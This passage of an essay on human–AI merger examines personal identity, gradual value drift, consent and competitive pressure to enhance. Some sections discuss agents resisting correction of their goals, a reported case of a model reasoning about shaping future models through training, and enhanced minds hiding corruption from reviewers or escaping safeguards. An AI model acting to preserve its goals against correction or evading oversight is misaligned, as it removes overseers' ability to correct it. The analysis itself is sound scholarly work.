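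Schneider thinks consciousness would be easier to investigate than identity. In her proposed "chip test", surgeons replace a small part of a patient's brain with a chip, and researchers check whether the patient reports losing some aspect of experience, such as part of their vision. A reported loss would be good evidence that this kind of chip was unsuitable.

In the meantime, Turner and Schneider want a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration to make sellers disclose the dispute about identity, much as drug companies disclose side effects. They suggest counselling like the sessions many American medical centres require before genetic testing. This would help make consent valid, since a volunteer who has never heard that the procedure might end her existence is not adequately informed. They also advise that devices should supplement intact brain tissue instead of replacing it,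 which removes the clearest danger on the bodily account, but they caution that even a supplement might change someone so radically that the person would not survive.

This last danger is easy to see in the version of the psychological account held by the philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, on which a person also needs a connected story of their own life. Turner and Schneider discuss wearable cameras whose pictures form a visual diary with some narrative structure. A merged AI system could go much further and interpret a person's whole past for them, which would make the story a biography instead of an autobiography. Whether that would weaken the person's identity depends on whether they have to compose the story themselves, which Turner and Schneider leave open.

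### Replacing a brain one part at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic about moving from a biological brain to a computer, provided that it happens slowly. In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 paper, Chalmers (2014) begins with consciousness. Suppose that tiny devices learn to imitate Dave's neurons and replace them one by one, until a computer does everything his brain used to do. Each device responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron would have, so Dave keeps behaving normally and saying that he is conscious.

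During this process, Dave's consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron or an even smaller part would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, Dave would at some point see only in black and white but sincerely describe a red sunset. He would reason as well as ever but be badly wrong about his own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

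Dave differs from people with brain damage who deny that they have gone blind, because they walk into furniture and he would not. A more serious objection is that the devices guarantee Dave would hold the same beliefs about his experience whether or not he had any, so his sincerity is weak evidence that he does. The same problem limits Schneider's chip test. It could detect a chip that disrupted the patient's thinking or speech, but a perfect imitation would produce the same reports even if it had ended the patient's experience.

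Chalmers then argues that Dave himself survives when surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months. The man at the end of any month seems to be the same man who began it. Because identity is transitive, the wholly electronic Dave at the end is then the original Dave. Speeding up the process shouldn't matter much. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes hours, he can probably survive one that takes minutes or seconds, and perhaps even one that happens all at once.

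The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy the heap, yet removing enough of them does. Dave might likewise survive to a smaller and smaller degree. Chalmers answers that, if so, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains would also be gradually killing us. A defender of the bodily account can reject this comparison because a living brain builds new matter into the same organism, which a surgeon installing silicon does not do.

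Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose technicians scan Dave without harming him and start an emulation, DigiDave. The biological original, BioDave, goes home to Dave's house and friends, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. This argument and the argument from gradual replacement can't both be right about instant destructive uploading. Chalmers leans towards the view that a person would survive instant destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, which he considers the safest method.

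Perfect imitation seriously limits the augmentation strategy, however, because devices that respond exactly as Dave's neurons did leave him no cleverer than before, unless the computer also runs faster than his brain. A merger that gave him new abilities would have to change how he thinks, and Chalmers's main argument does not cover that. Chalmers discusses enhancement only briefly. He suggests that someone survives a complete overhaul if it happens one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. He may be right, but the person at the end could still have very little in common with the person who agreed to the change.

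### How much of the person carries on

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that how much of a person carries on matters more than whether the result is strictly the same person. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares people with nations. Once historians have described how the Norman Conquest changed England's people and political system, there is no further fact to discover about whether the nation survived. On what Parfit calls the Complex View, personal identity is similar, consisting in bodily and psychological relations that hold to a greater or lesser degree. On the Simple View, which matches the further-fact account, there is always an additional all-or-nothing fact.

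Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from continuity. Two stages of a life are connected by direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. They are continuous if a chain of such links joins them, even if few links connect them directly. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of a particular day in her childhood, but she is continuous with the child she was then if on each day since she remembered the day before.

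Gradual enhancement could preserve continuity while destroying most of the connectedness. Suppose each year of upgrades leaves a volunteer with 90 per cent of her remaining direct links to the person who consented. After 20 years she would have about 12 per cent of the original links (0.9^20). Each stage would be closely connected to the one before it, so she would meet Chalmers's condition for survival, but she would have lost most of what she had hoped to keep.

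Parfit uses an imaginary operation to argue that identity itself is not what matters in survival. Surgeons separate the two halves of a person's brain and put them into different bodies, and both halves work well. The two resulting people cannot both be identical to the original. But if only one half had survived, the original would have had everything worth wanting from survival, and the survival of the other half too can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. On Parfit's view, what matters is the original's psychological relation to each resulting person.

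Eric Olson rejects the psychological account of identity and is a leading defender of the view that people are organisms. He doubts that transferring information could move anyone to a computer, but in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) he also asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it didn't move us there. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, disagrees with Olson's separation of identity from practical concerns and argues that any account of identity has ethical implications. Most people would probably side with Gurba if they were offered a painless death and replacement by a duplicate.

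In Parfit's best-known story about changing values, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade in time, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he says, "I want you to think that I cease to exist."

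In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document. She could refuse if she thought he could no longer judge clearly, just as a friend who has promised to withhold cigarettes can ignore an addict's pleas. But Parfit supposes that the husband's judgement is sound. She may still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married, and she sees this cynical landowner as only his "later self". On this view, only the young man could release her, and he no longer exists.

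A volunteer for merger might make a similar arrangement by asking a friend to have her device removed if she stops caring about other people. The friend would be in a harder position than the Russian's wife, who only has to refuse to let him change who gets some land. Removing the device would mean operating on the merged woman against her will. If she is a different self, the volunteer's consent looks less like permission to operate on her.

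Parfit's view also weakens the volunteer's promises to other people. Suppose she pledges to use her new abilities to protect humanity. Parfit thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, so a merged self with few connections to her could say it had promised nothing. He does not think this is inevitable, since a later self might inherit her commitments, as some people think children inherit their parents' commitments. But the rest of humanity would be unwise to rely on the pledge alone.

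### Same person, same values

The Russian's claim that he would cease to exist sounds exaggerated, because the landowner has the young man's body, name and memories. The philosopher Rebecca Chan's *Transformed By Faith* (2019) helps make sense of it by distinguishing being the same person metaphysically from being the same person practically. Practical identity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, consists of core preferences, life goals, ways of dealing with the world and similar traits. The landowner is metaphysically the same person as the young socialist but practically a different one.

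Chan holds that the practical self is the one that matters for self-interest, and applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite happiness. If faith would give an unbeliever a different practical self, the believer's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever who is deciding. A company that advertises the bliss of life merged with machines would face the same objection, because a volunteer could accept that she would survive the operation and still doubt that the bliss would benefit her.

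This seems too strong as a general account of self-interest. In 1970 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who learns that he will be tortured tomorrow, and that his memories and character will be erased first. Most people would still be terrified, which suggests that they care what happens to them even if little of their practical self remains. Chan's distinction is more convincing for benefits that depend on what someone values. A volunteer can sensibly dread pain in a life she would not recognise, yet not care about achievements in it that she considers worthless.

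A person can therefore survive the change but lose their values, or cease to exist while a successor keeps those values. In the table, "same person" refers to metaphysical identity, and "values" means what the person cares about.

| Outcome | Example | Does it serve the augmentation strategy? | Can a self-interested chooser accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same values | An implant improves reasoning and leaves the owner's character alone | Yes, if the gain in ability is large enough | Yes |
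| Same person, new values | An implant makes its owner content but indifferent to strangers | No, unless the new values are at least as good | Only if she cares about her future whatever she comes to value |
| New person, same values | A scan destroys the brain, and the emulation is somebody else who shares its owner's concerns | Yes | No, though she might accept it as a sacrifice |
| New person, new values | A faulty scan produces a stranger with distorted motives | No | No |

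The augmentation strategy works only if the values survive, whoever holds them. A self-interested volunteer needs to survive herself and, on Chan's account, to keep her core values. Only an outcome that preserves both the person and the values clearly satisfies everyone. People planning an augmentation programme could therefore leave unresolved whether an upload would be the volunteer or a stranger, since an accurate one would serve their purpose either way. That gives them a conflict of interest when they describe the risks to her, because they would not count her death as a failure of the programme if it left a well-motivated emulation behind.

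A case's row depends partly on the theory of identity. An accurate emulation is the same person on most psychological accounts and a new one on bodily accounts. Psychological accounts also make it harder to separate the person from their values, because preferences are part of what carries over when a person survives, and surveys suggest that people consider moral traits especially central to who they are. But on these accounts, a change of values that left memories, skills and other traits in place would not usually end the person.

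Copies with the same values can also conflict, because some of those values concern the person who holds them. If Dave wants to stop a pandemic, BioDave and DigiDave can work on it together. If Dave wants to live in his house and stay married to his wife, each of them wants those things for himself, so they become rivals even if the copy is perfect. Emulating a volunteer would reproduce her wish to survive and be in charge as faithfully as her concern for others, and running a thousand copies would create a thousand people who each had that wish for themselves.

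### Who counts as "us"

A similar problem arises for humanity as a whole, since people who want to prevent human extinction rarely say who has to survive. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. The philosopher Toby Ord explicitly counts any new kinds of moral agents we create as part of humanity. Sauchelli asks whether some AI systems could then be among "us". If they could, we might not have died out in a future containing only them.

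On the bodily account, a non-biological AI could never be one of us. Sauchelli imagines an environmental disaster that forces people to replace everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with artificial material. A bodily theorist who takes us to be whole organisms would have to call the result our extinction, even if every operation succeeded. Sauchelli suspects that many researchers who worry about extinction would disagree, and suggests that they should adopt a psychological account instead.

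On a psychological account, an AI with the right kind of conscious, continuous mental life could also be one of us, perhaps one of "our exceptionally gifted brethren", if consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. Sauchelli doubts that present systems qualify, and is not convinced that non-biological systems could have our kind of consciousness. Merged or uploaded humans would have a better claim to be one of us than a machine built from scratch, because their memories and intentions would continue those of particular people.

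Counting as some of us would not make the successors safe. Sauchelli accepts that it might be a catastrophe if conscious superintelligent beings who counted as some of us violently destroyed every *Homo sapiens*, even though "we" would not have gone extinct. A merged population could have a strong claim to be human and still be willing to kill everyone who had declined to merge.

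## How values can be lost one agreed step at a time

The augmentation strategy depends on volunteers keeping their values. A well-known 2008 argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro suggests that a sufficiently intelligent agent will preserve its own values, because it is more likely to achieve its current goals if its future self still pursues them. By this reasoning, a volunteer who wants to protect other people should refuse a drug that would make her indifferent to them, even if she wouldn't mind afterwards, because she would do less to protect them.

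In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this aim goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, since agents routinely change their lesser goals when they learn something new. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent might change a final goal on purpose. It might want to win the trust of others who can see its goals, or to please those who care what its goals are. It might have a final goal about its own goals, as a selfish person might want to become compassionate. It might also drop a goal that rarely matters because storing it takes more resources than the goal is worth.

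Bostrom suggests that for software agents that can swap memories and copy themselves, keeping the same goals could be a key part of survival, much as Parfit's young Russian thought it was for him. But someone who wants to keep their goals may still lose them, and Bostrom also warns that uploading or later enhancement could corrupt them.

### When an agent protects its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They imagine an agent that can rewrite its own goals or behaviour at every step and always chooses the option with the highest expected value:

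V = E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …]

Each h is a record of everything that has happened up to that step. The utility function u represents the agent's goals by scoring each record from 0 to 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. E is the expected value.

An agent that can change itself could apply this formula in several ways. It could score the future by its current goals or by the goals it will have by then. It could also assume that it will keep behaving as it does now, or account for how a change would affect its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

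| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Future behaviour it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Either kind | It gives itself goals that anything would satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | The same as now | It is indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Whatever the change would produce | It makes only harmless changes |

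One example is a program that gets a reward for winning at chess. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives a score of 1. The hedonistic agent types the command because its total then becomes 1 + γ + γ² + …, the highest possible. If γ is 0.9, that total is 10, however badly the agent plays. The realistic agent predicts that it would no longer aim to win after the change and would play worse, so it does not type the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent between typing the command and not typing it.

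Hibbard had proved an earlier version of the result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only when the change is a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent is safe even if it breaks ties at random. They admit that part of this is "nearly tautological", since an agent that judges everything by its present goals will serve those goals well. The result does not show that present goals are the right ones.

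A volunteer who decides to merge because her merged self will be delighted reasons like the hedonistic agent. One who accepts a memory implant without asking what else it might change is more like the ignorant agent. Only a volunteer who foresees the change and judges it by her present values has the protection Omohundro described.

Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a current AI model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training could shape later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

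### Why people may not protect theirs

People are badly placed to reason like the realistic agent, partly because they do not know exactly what their values are. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would try to clarify their goals. For instance, a program that plays both chess and checkers has to settle how much each game matters, and it can record the answer in a utility function. People have no such record. Bostrom thinks this may be why they often seem happy to let their values drift, since what looks like a change could be a discovery about what they valued all along. A volunteer who cared less about strangers after an upgrade could conclude that she had never cared about them very much.

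She also cannot inspect her values directly. She can ask herself what matters to her, but the device may have changed the mind she answers with. An old diary or a friend's memory would be better evidence, but both record only what she said and did, which she might now explain differently.

Predicting the change is even harder. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Their model also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. A volunteer who reasoned perfectly about her own choices could still lose her values through a software update that her implant's maker chose.

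People may still be careful about large changes they can see coming. Hardly anyone would accept a device advertised as removing their conscience, but small changes are easier to accept.

### Gandhi and the murder pill

The blogger Scott Alexander shows how this could happen in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, because he does not want anyone to die. Then somebody offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. A Gandhi with 99 per cent of his original reluctance is still a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

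The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has already taken five, and he cares a little less about non-violence. If he is always comfortable becoming slightly more violent than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

Suppose each pill leaves him with 99 per cent of the reluctance he had just before taking it. After n pills he has 0.99ⁿ of his original reluctance. Ten pills leave him with 90.4 per cent, and 69 leave him with just under half.

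A simple set of figures shows how every step could look worthwhile. Suppose that Gandhi thinks the harm from taking n pills is equivalent to losing 0.1n² million dollars for charity. His net gain, in millions, is then

n − 0.1n²

One pill is worth 0.9 to Gandhi, and five are worth 2.5, the most he can gain. Ten are worth nothing, and 69 are worth −407. But if each later Gandhi measures the harm from his own starting point, the next pill always seems worth 0.9. He could take 69 pills one at a time, each looking like a gain, and end up with a result the original Gandhi would have considered a disaster.

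In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a Gandhi who takes the first pill because he assumes he will stop at five makes the ignorant agent's mistake. He judges by his present values but expects his later selves to act on them too. If he realised they would keep taking pills, he would refuse even the first. Alexander finds this odd, because Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change nobody would notice. Gandhi would do better if he could take a few pills and be sure of stopping.

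If the first Gandhi sets a limit of 90 per cent and his later selves respect it, he can take ten pills, because an eleventh would leave him with 89.5 per cent of his original reluctance. The limit has to be measured against the original Gandhi's reluctance. If he set a new limit every ten pills, at 90 per cent of his remaining reluctance, he would have only 49.5 per cent of the original left after seven rounds, without ever crossing the limit in force at the time.

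The same could happen to a volunteer whose implant gets regular upgrades. She might be competent, well informed about the next upgrade and free to refuse it on all 69 occasions. Each consent would be valid, but her original self never agreed to the total change and might have refused it. Everyday reliance on AI systems could change people in the same gradual way, without any formal consent.

The arithmetic assumes that every step goes in the same direction. If each upgrade were equally likely to strengthen or weaken her concern for others by 1 per cent, the typical change after 69 upgrades would be only about 8 per cent (√69 × 1 per cent). Steady drift needs a cause, and customer preference could plausibly be one. A company that keeps the upgrades its customers like best would tend to select those that make customers like upgrades more.

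### Limits that a cleverer self would keep

Alexander uses the term "Schelling fence" for the line that Gandhi needs, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on options that stand out. Alexander's everyday example is someone playing a computer game at midnight, when ten more minutes of play always seems better than going to bed, and the same is true at 12.10. A player who decides earlier in the evening to stop at midnight can treat the choice as stopping then or probably playing all night.

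Midnight works as a limit because anyone can read a clock. No instrument can show when a person has 90 per cent of her original compassion left, so a volunteer would do better to limit what the device does. "It may read signals from the brain but never send any" is a distinctive rule that an engineer can check, but it would rule out most of what merger is supposed to offer. Any fixed limit may also block both improvement and corruption of her values, because she sets it before learning anything from the change.

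The later self also has to keep to the limit. Alexander suggests that Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. This might work because the pill affects his reluctance to murder but not his honesty. An implant, however, might weaken a volunteer's respect for promises along with her other values. Gandhi could instead give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. With the figures above, a Gandhi who has taken five pills expects to gain the equivalent of $2.5 million from taking five more, so the possessions have to be worth more than that to him by then. If a change of values has made him stop caring about them, the threat is useless. It also works only once, because after the friend has destroyed everything, Gandhi has nothing to lose by taking a seventh pill.

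Arrangements like this are often called Ulysses contracts. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement with their doctors, asking in advance to be treated during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time.

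Ulysses had advantages that a volunteer for merger would lack. The song did not affect his crew, he could not break the ropes, and he became himself again once the ship had passed the Sirens. A merger might never wear off, in which case the volunteer would never recover and thank the people who had held her to the contract. Her more intelligent self might also find a loophole in it, or talk her friends out of enforcing it. Doctors can justify overruling a manic patient because mania impairs judgement, but a merged person might do better than her doctors on every test of competence. Ordinary consent law would then let her withdraw.

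The volunteer could avoid part of this difficulty by using the contract only to prevent further upgrades. Enforcing it would then mean refusing to supply something, which is much easier to defend than operating on someone against her will. This would work best if upgrades were blocked unless people acted to allow them. For example, the maker might need separate approval from five people in different places before releasing one. The merged self would then have to persuade all five, provided she could not build the upgrade herself.

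Bostrom describes how an agent that wants others to trust it could adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let them verify that it has done so. If engineers could give a volunteer such a goal and verify it, her later self would keep her promises because she wanted to. Nobody can currently do either, and small changes could erode this goal just as they erode her other values.

Waiting periods are easier to arrange. A delay before the first operation gives the volunteer time to get over a passing enthusiasm and to learn more. A delay between upgrades does less, because the last upgrade has already changed the person who is waiting, and if the change lasts she will still want the next one when the delay ends. Delays do give other people more time to notice a problem, provided that someone other than the volunteer controls the timetable. Sixty-nine upgrades would take nearly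 six years at one a month, and 69 years at one a year. But delays also slow the gains in ability that are supposed to keep people level with machines.

An enhancement may be irreversible even if the device can be removed, because the brain may have adapted to it and the person may no longer want to go back. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent resists changes to its utility function even when its designers want to correct a mistake. A merged person with corrupted values would likewise have reason to protect them, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons. So a volunteer might gradually lose her values during the early upgrades without being able to tell, and later become intelligent enough to defend the values that had replaced them.

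One way around this would be to make reversal the default. The device could shut down every month unless people without implants renewed it, so stopping would not require the merged self's agreement. This protection would fail if she learned to renew the device herself, or if so many people depended on her work that nobody dared to let it lapse.

Nearly all these safeguards rely on unenhanced people to judge when something has gone wrong, and their judgment depends heavily on which earlier version of the volunteer they compare her with. Suppose that each upgrade removes 1 per cent of her remaining commitment, and that reviewers can detect a loss only when it reaches 5 per cent. They will never object if they compare her with how she was just before the latest upgrade, but they will notice after the sixth upgrade if they compare her with how she was at the start. They therefore need good records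 from before the first upgrade, including how she behaved when being kind or honest was against her own interests.

A much cleverer volunteer could still hide her corruption from unenhanced reviewers. Reviewers only one upgrade behind her could follow her reasoning better, but their standards might have drifted too. The safest arrangement would let unenhanced people refuse an upgrade whenever they could not tell whether the last one had done harm. But that would halt the programme at about the point where they could no longer understand her, which might be well short of the level of ability the programme needs.

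### Kitamura's limit on consent

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, tries to express a limit on consent mathematically. Kitamura models a brain-computer interface, brain organoids (pieces of brain tissue, grown from stem cells, that surgeons might one day add to a person's brain), and a hybrid of the two. Kitamura rates each by how much it could increase a person's capacity to process information, how far it threatens their identity, and whether their consent remains their own.

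The limit on consent rests on the assumption that any processing which directly determines whether consent is valid must take place in the user's brain. An external computer can help, but only by exchanging information with the brain. If B is the brain's own capacity and F is the amount of information exchanged, Kitamura writes the capacity for consent as

C = g(B, F), where F ≤ B

The function g increases with both quantities. Since F cannot be larger than B, C cannot exceed g(B, B), however powerful the computer is. Organoids add to B itself, and Kitamura concludes that they remove the limit.

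The first part of this is plausible. If a machine works out whether a volunteer should accept an upgrade and she just passes on its answer, it is hard to say she has agreed to anything. But the amount of processing a brain does is a poor measure of valid consent. Patients validly consent to operations they could never have planned, because they understand the main risks and trust the surgeon. And a machine could mislead someone with one short, false sentence that her brain could easily process.

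The mathematics does not show that organoids make the capacity for consent unlimited either, because a function can increase forever without passing a fixed value. For example, x/(1 + x) rises whenever x does but never reaches 1. The conclusion also requires the organoid to count as part of the user's own brain when she consents, yet in the same model a larger organoid is a greater threat to her identity. It is odd to treat the new tissue's contribution to the decision as fully hers if that tissue might turn her into somebody else.

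Kitamura's finding that interfaces carry no identity risk is true only because of how the model defines that risk. The risk depends on the organoid's size and is zero when there is no organoid, as with an interface. The model would therefore assign zero risk both to a device that moved a cursor and to one that did 99 per cent of a person's thinking and rewrote their memories. On a psychological account of identity, the second device could easily be the greatest threat of all.

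The hybrid's advantage has a similar origin. For the same total gain in capacity, the organoid in a hybrid can be smaller than one used alone, because the interface provides the rest of the gain. If the risk depends only on the organoid's size, the hybrid is safer. Even then, the advantage may not last. Kitamura assumes that AI ability grows exponentially and that people augment themselves just enough to keep up. If AI ability doubled every year and the organoid always provided half of the gain, the hybrid's organoid would reach any given size less than a year after an organoid used alone.

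Kitamura also concludes that interfaces will eventually fall behind AI and that people will then need organoids or a hybrid. But the model doesn't limit how much processing an interface can add. Interfaces fall behind only because Kitamura assumes that people will put their identity and the authenticity of their consent first, and so treats the limit on consent as a limit on ability. Someone who cared less about consent could keep upgrading, so even if people should perhaps stop at that limit, the model gives no reason to expect that they will.

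The assumption behind that limit does reflect a real difficulty with upgrades that come in steps. When the volunteer considers her next upgrade with the device switched on, the machine may be making part of the decision. With it switched off, the decision is more clearly her own, but she may not understand what she is agreeing to. Her doctors could ask her once with the device on and once with it off, and proceed only if she agreed both times. But this would limit her to upgrades she could understand without the device, ruling out many that a more capable mind might want.

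## Consent under competitive pressure and for other people

A volunteer could fully understand an upgrade and still agree to it only because she feared what would happen if she refused. Kurzweil said that people who refuse would not be around for long, and Musk said they would be left behind. If they are right, her alternatives to merging are obsolescence or death. Valid consent must be free from coercion, so it matters where this pressure comes from. Her decision would also affect people who have not consented to it.

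### Threats, offers and bad options

Having only one tolerable option does not by itself make consent invalid. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient with a gangrenous leg that he will die unless she amputates it. He can still validly consent. A robber who demands money at gunpoint also leaves the victim one tolerable option, but the victim's agreement is not valid. The robber created the danger to get the agreement, whereas the surgeon is offering a way out of a danger she did not create.

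In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that a threat makes refusing worse for someone than it would otherwise have been, while an offer makes accepting better. Both depend on a baseline, which Nozick showed can be disputed. An owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Alan Wertheimer chose the moral baseline in *Coercion* (1987). On his account, a proposal coerces someone if carrying out the threatened consequence would be wrong and the person has no reasonable alternative to giving in.

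This explains why the engineer whose employer threatened to dismiss her unless she had an implant did not validly consent. An employer may require a pilot to wear glasses, but sacking someone for refusing surgery on a healthy brain would wrong her. It is less clear whether her consent would be valid if she were applying for a new job open only to people with implants. The company takes away nothing she already had, so this looks like an offer. But if every employer in her field did the same, she would be no better off than if her own employer had threatened her.

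Nozick thought a choice could be voluntary despite this kind of competition. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined 26 women and 26 men who all rank the other sex in the same order. The most popular pair marry, then the next, until the last two must marry each other or stay single. Nozick argued that the last two still choose voluntarily because everyone else acted within their rights. The engineer's colleagues might likewise be within their rights to get implants and outperform her. Serena Olsaretti disagrees with Nozick. She holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. On her view, the man with gangrene does not choose voluntarily either, yet the surgeon may still operate. So we cannot tell whether the volunteer's consent is valid just from whether she has an acceptable alternative. It also matters who took the alternatives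 away and whether they had a right to do so.

That is awkward for Altman and Musk, who each run an AI company and helped to found an interface company. A surgeon who had poisoned a patient could not treat the patient's desperation as an ordinary reason to operate. Each developer can answer that competitors would build the same dangerous systems anyway, so they are warning people rather than threatening them. This is a fair defence for one company but not for all of them together. Still, there is no evidence that any of them is building dangerous AI to sell implants, so "coercion" seems too strong a word.

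A merger company could exploit a frightened customer even if she validly consents to the surgery and gains from the deal. In an English case of 1903, the master of a tug offered two ships in danger "£1,000 or no rope". Those in charge of the ships agreed, and were better off than with no rope, but the court cut the payment to £200. A merger company could similarly take unfair advantage of a customer's fear by demanding permanent access to her brain data, or permission to change the device without asking again. The remedy would be to correct the terms, as the court did, and let her keep the device. If someone had coerced her, however, the surgeon should not operate at all.

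### When everyone agrees to what nobody wants

Competition can lead people to merge even if everyone would prefer that nobody did. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to merge. The table gives the value of each outcome to Ana, then to Ben.

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben merges |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays as she is** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana merges** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ben doesn't merge, Ana gets 4 by merging and 3 by not merging. If Ben merges, she gets 2 by merging and 0 by not merging. Merging is better for each of them whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, they both merge and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if neither merged.

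Ana and Ben may both be competent and fully informed, and neither has threatened the other. Their consent is valid and their choices are rational, but agreeing to merge given what the other might do is different from agreeing that both should merge. A billion signed consent forms would therefore not prove that people wanted a merged world.

The pressure also grows as more people merge. Let x be the fraction of a large population that has merged, and suppose each person meets the others at random and gets the values in the table. Then

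value of merging = 4 − 2x

value of not merging = 3 − 3x

When a share x of the population has merged, merging is worth 1 + x more than not merging, so the advantage grows from 1 at the start to nearly 2 by the end. Average welfare is 3 − 2x + x², which falls from 3 to 2 as everyone merges. When half have merged, those who merged get 3 each, the same as before anyone merged, and the others have dropped to 1.5.

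A penalty for merging could prevent this. It would have to be more than 2, because Ana gains 2 by merging when Ben has merged. A penalty between 1 and 2 would be enough only if each trusted the other not to merge. Without a penalty, each could still agree to hold back for as long as the other did. Suppose they get the values in the table every year, and each counts next year as 0.9 times as important as this one. If Ana merged secretly and Ben followed as soon as he found out, she would gain overall only if she could hide it for at least seven years. An implant under the skull might be easy to hide. And if merging alone made her powerful enough to stop Ben from following, the agreement would give her no reason to hold back.

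Whether Ana and Ben face a dilemma depends on the payoffs. If both merging were worth 5 each, they would have none. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), argued that enhancements often help other people too. Literacy is more useful to each reader when others can read, and a cleverer population might produce better medicine for everyone. Being taller than other people, by contrast, is an advantage that disappears when everyone grows. Merger might bring both kinds of advantage, but people who promote it as a way to avoid being left behind are appealing to the kind that disappears when everyone merges.

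Proponents would also object to the payoff of 3 for nobody merging, since they expect unmerged humanity to lose control to machines. Suppose that losing control is worth only 1 to each person and has probability r if nobody merges. The expected value of nobody merging is then 3 − 2r each, so both merging, which is worth 2 each, is better if r is above 50 per cent. But Ana and Ben would merge whatever r was, so their decision would not be evidence that merging was necessary.

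### Whether people have to merge

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell objected that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. Russell took the danger seriously. An essay drawn from the book, IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, compares researchers who deny that human-level AI is possible to cancer biologists who say they always knew there would never be a cure.

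The objection is a good reason not to build the dangerous technology, but it does not help people decide what to do once somebody has built it. A man who has carelessly poisoned himself still needs the antidote. How strongly the objection counts against merger therefore depends on whether people can still correct the earlier mistake. In late 2026, several of the people building the technology argued that they can at least slow down.

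In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on choices and proposed legislation that would include audits, independent evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

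On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives preserving human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

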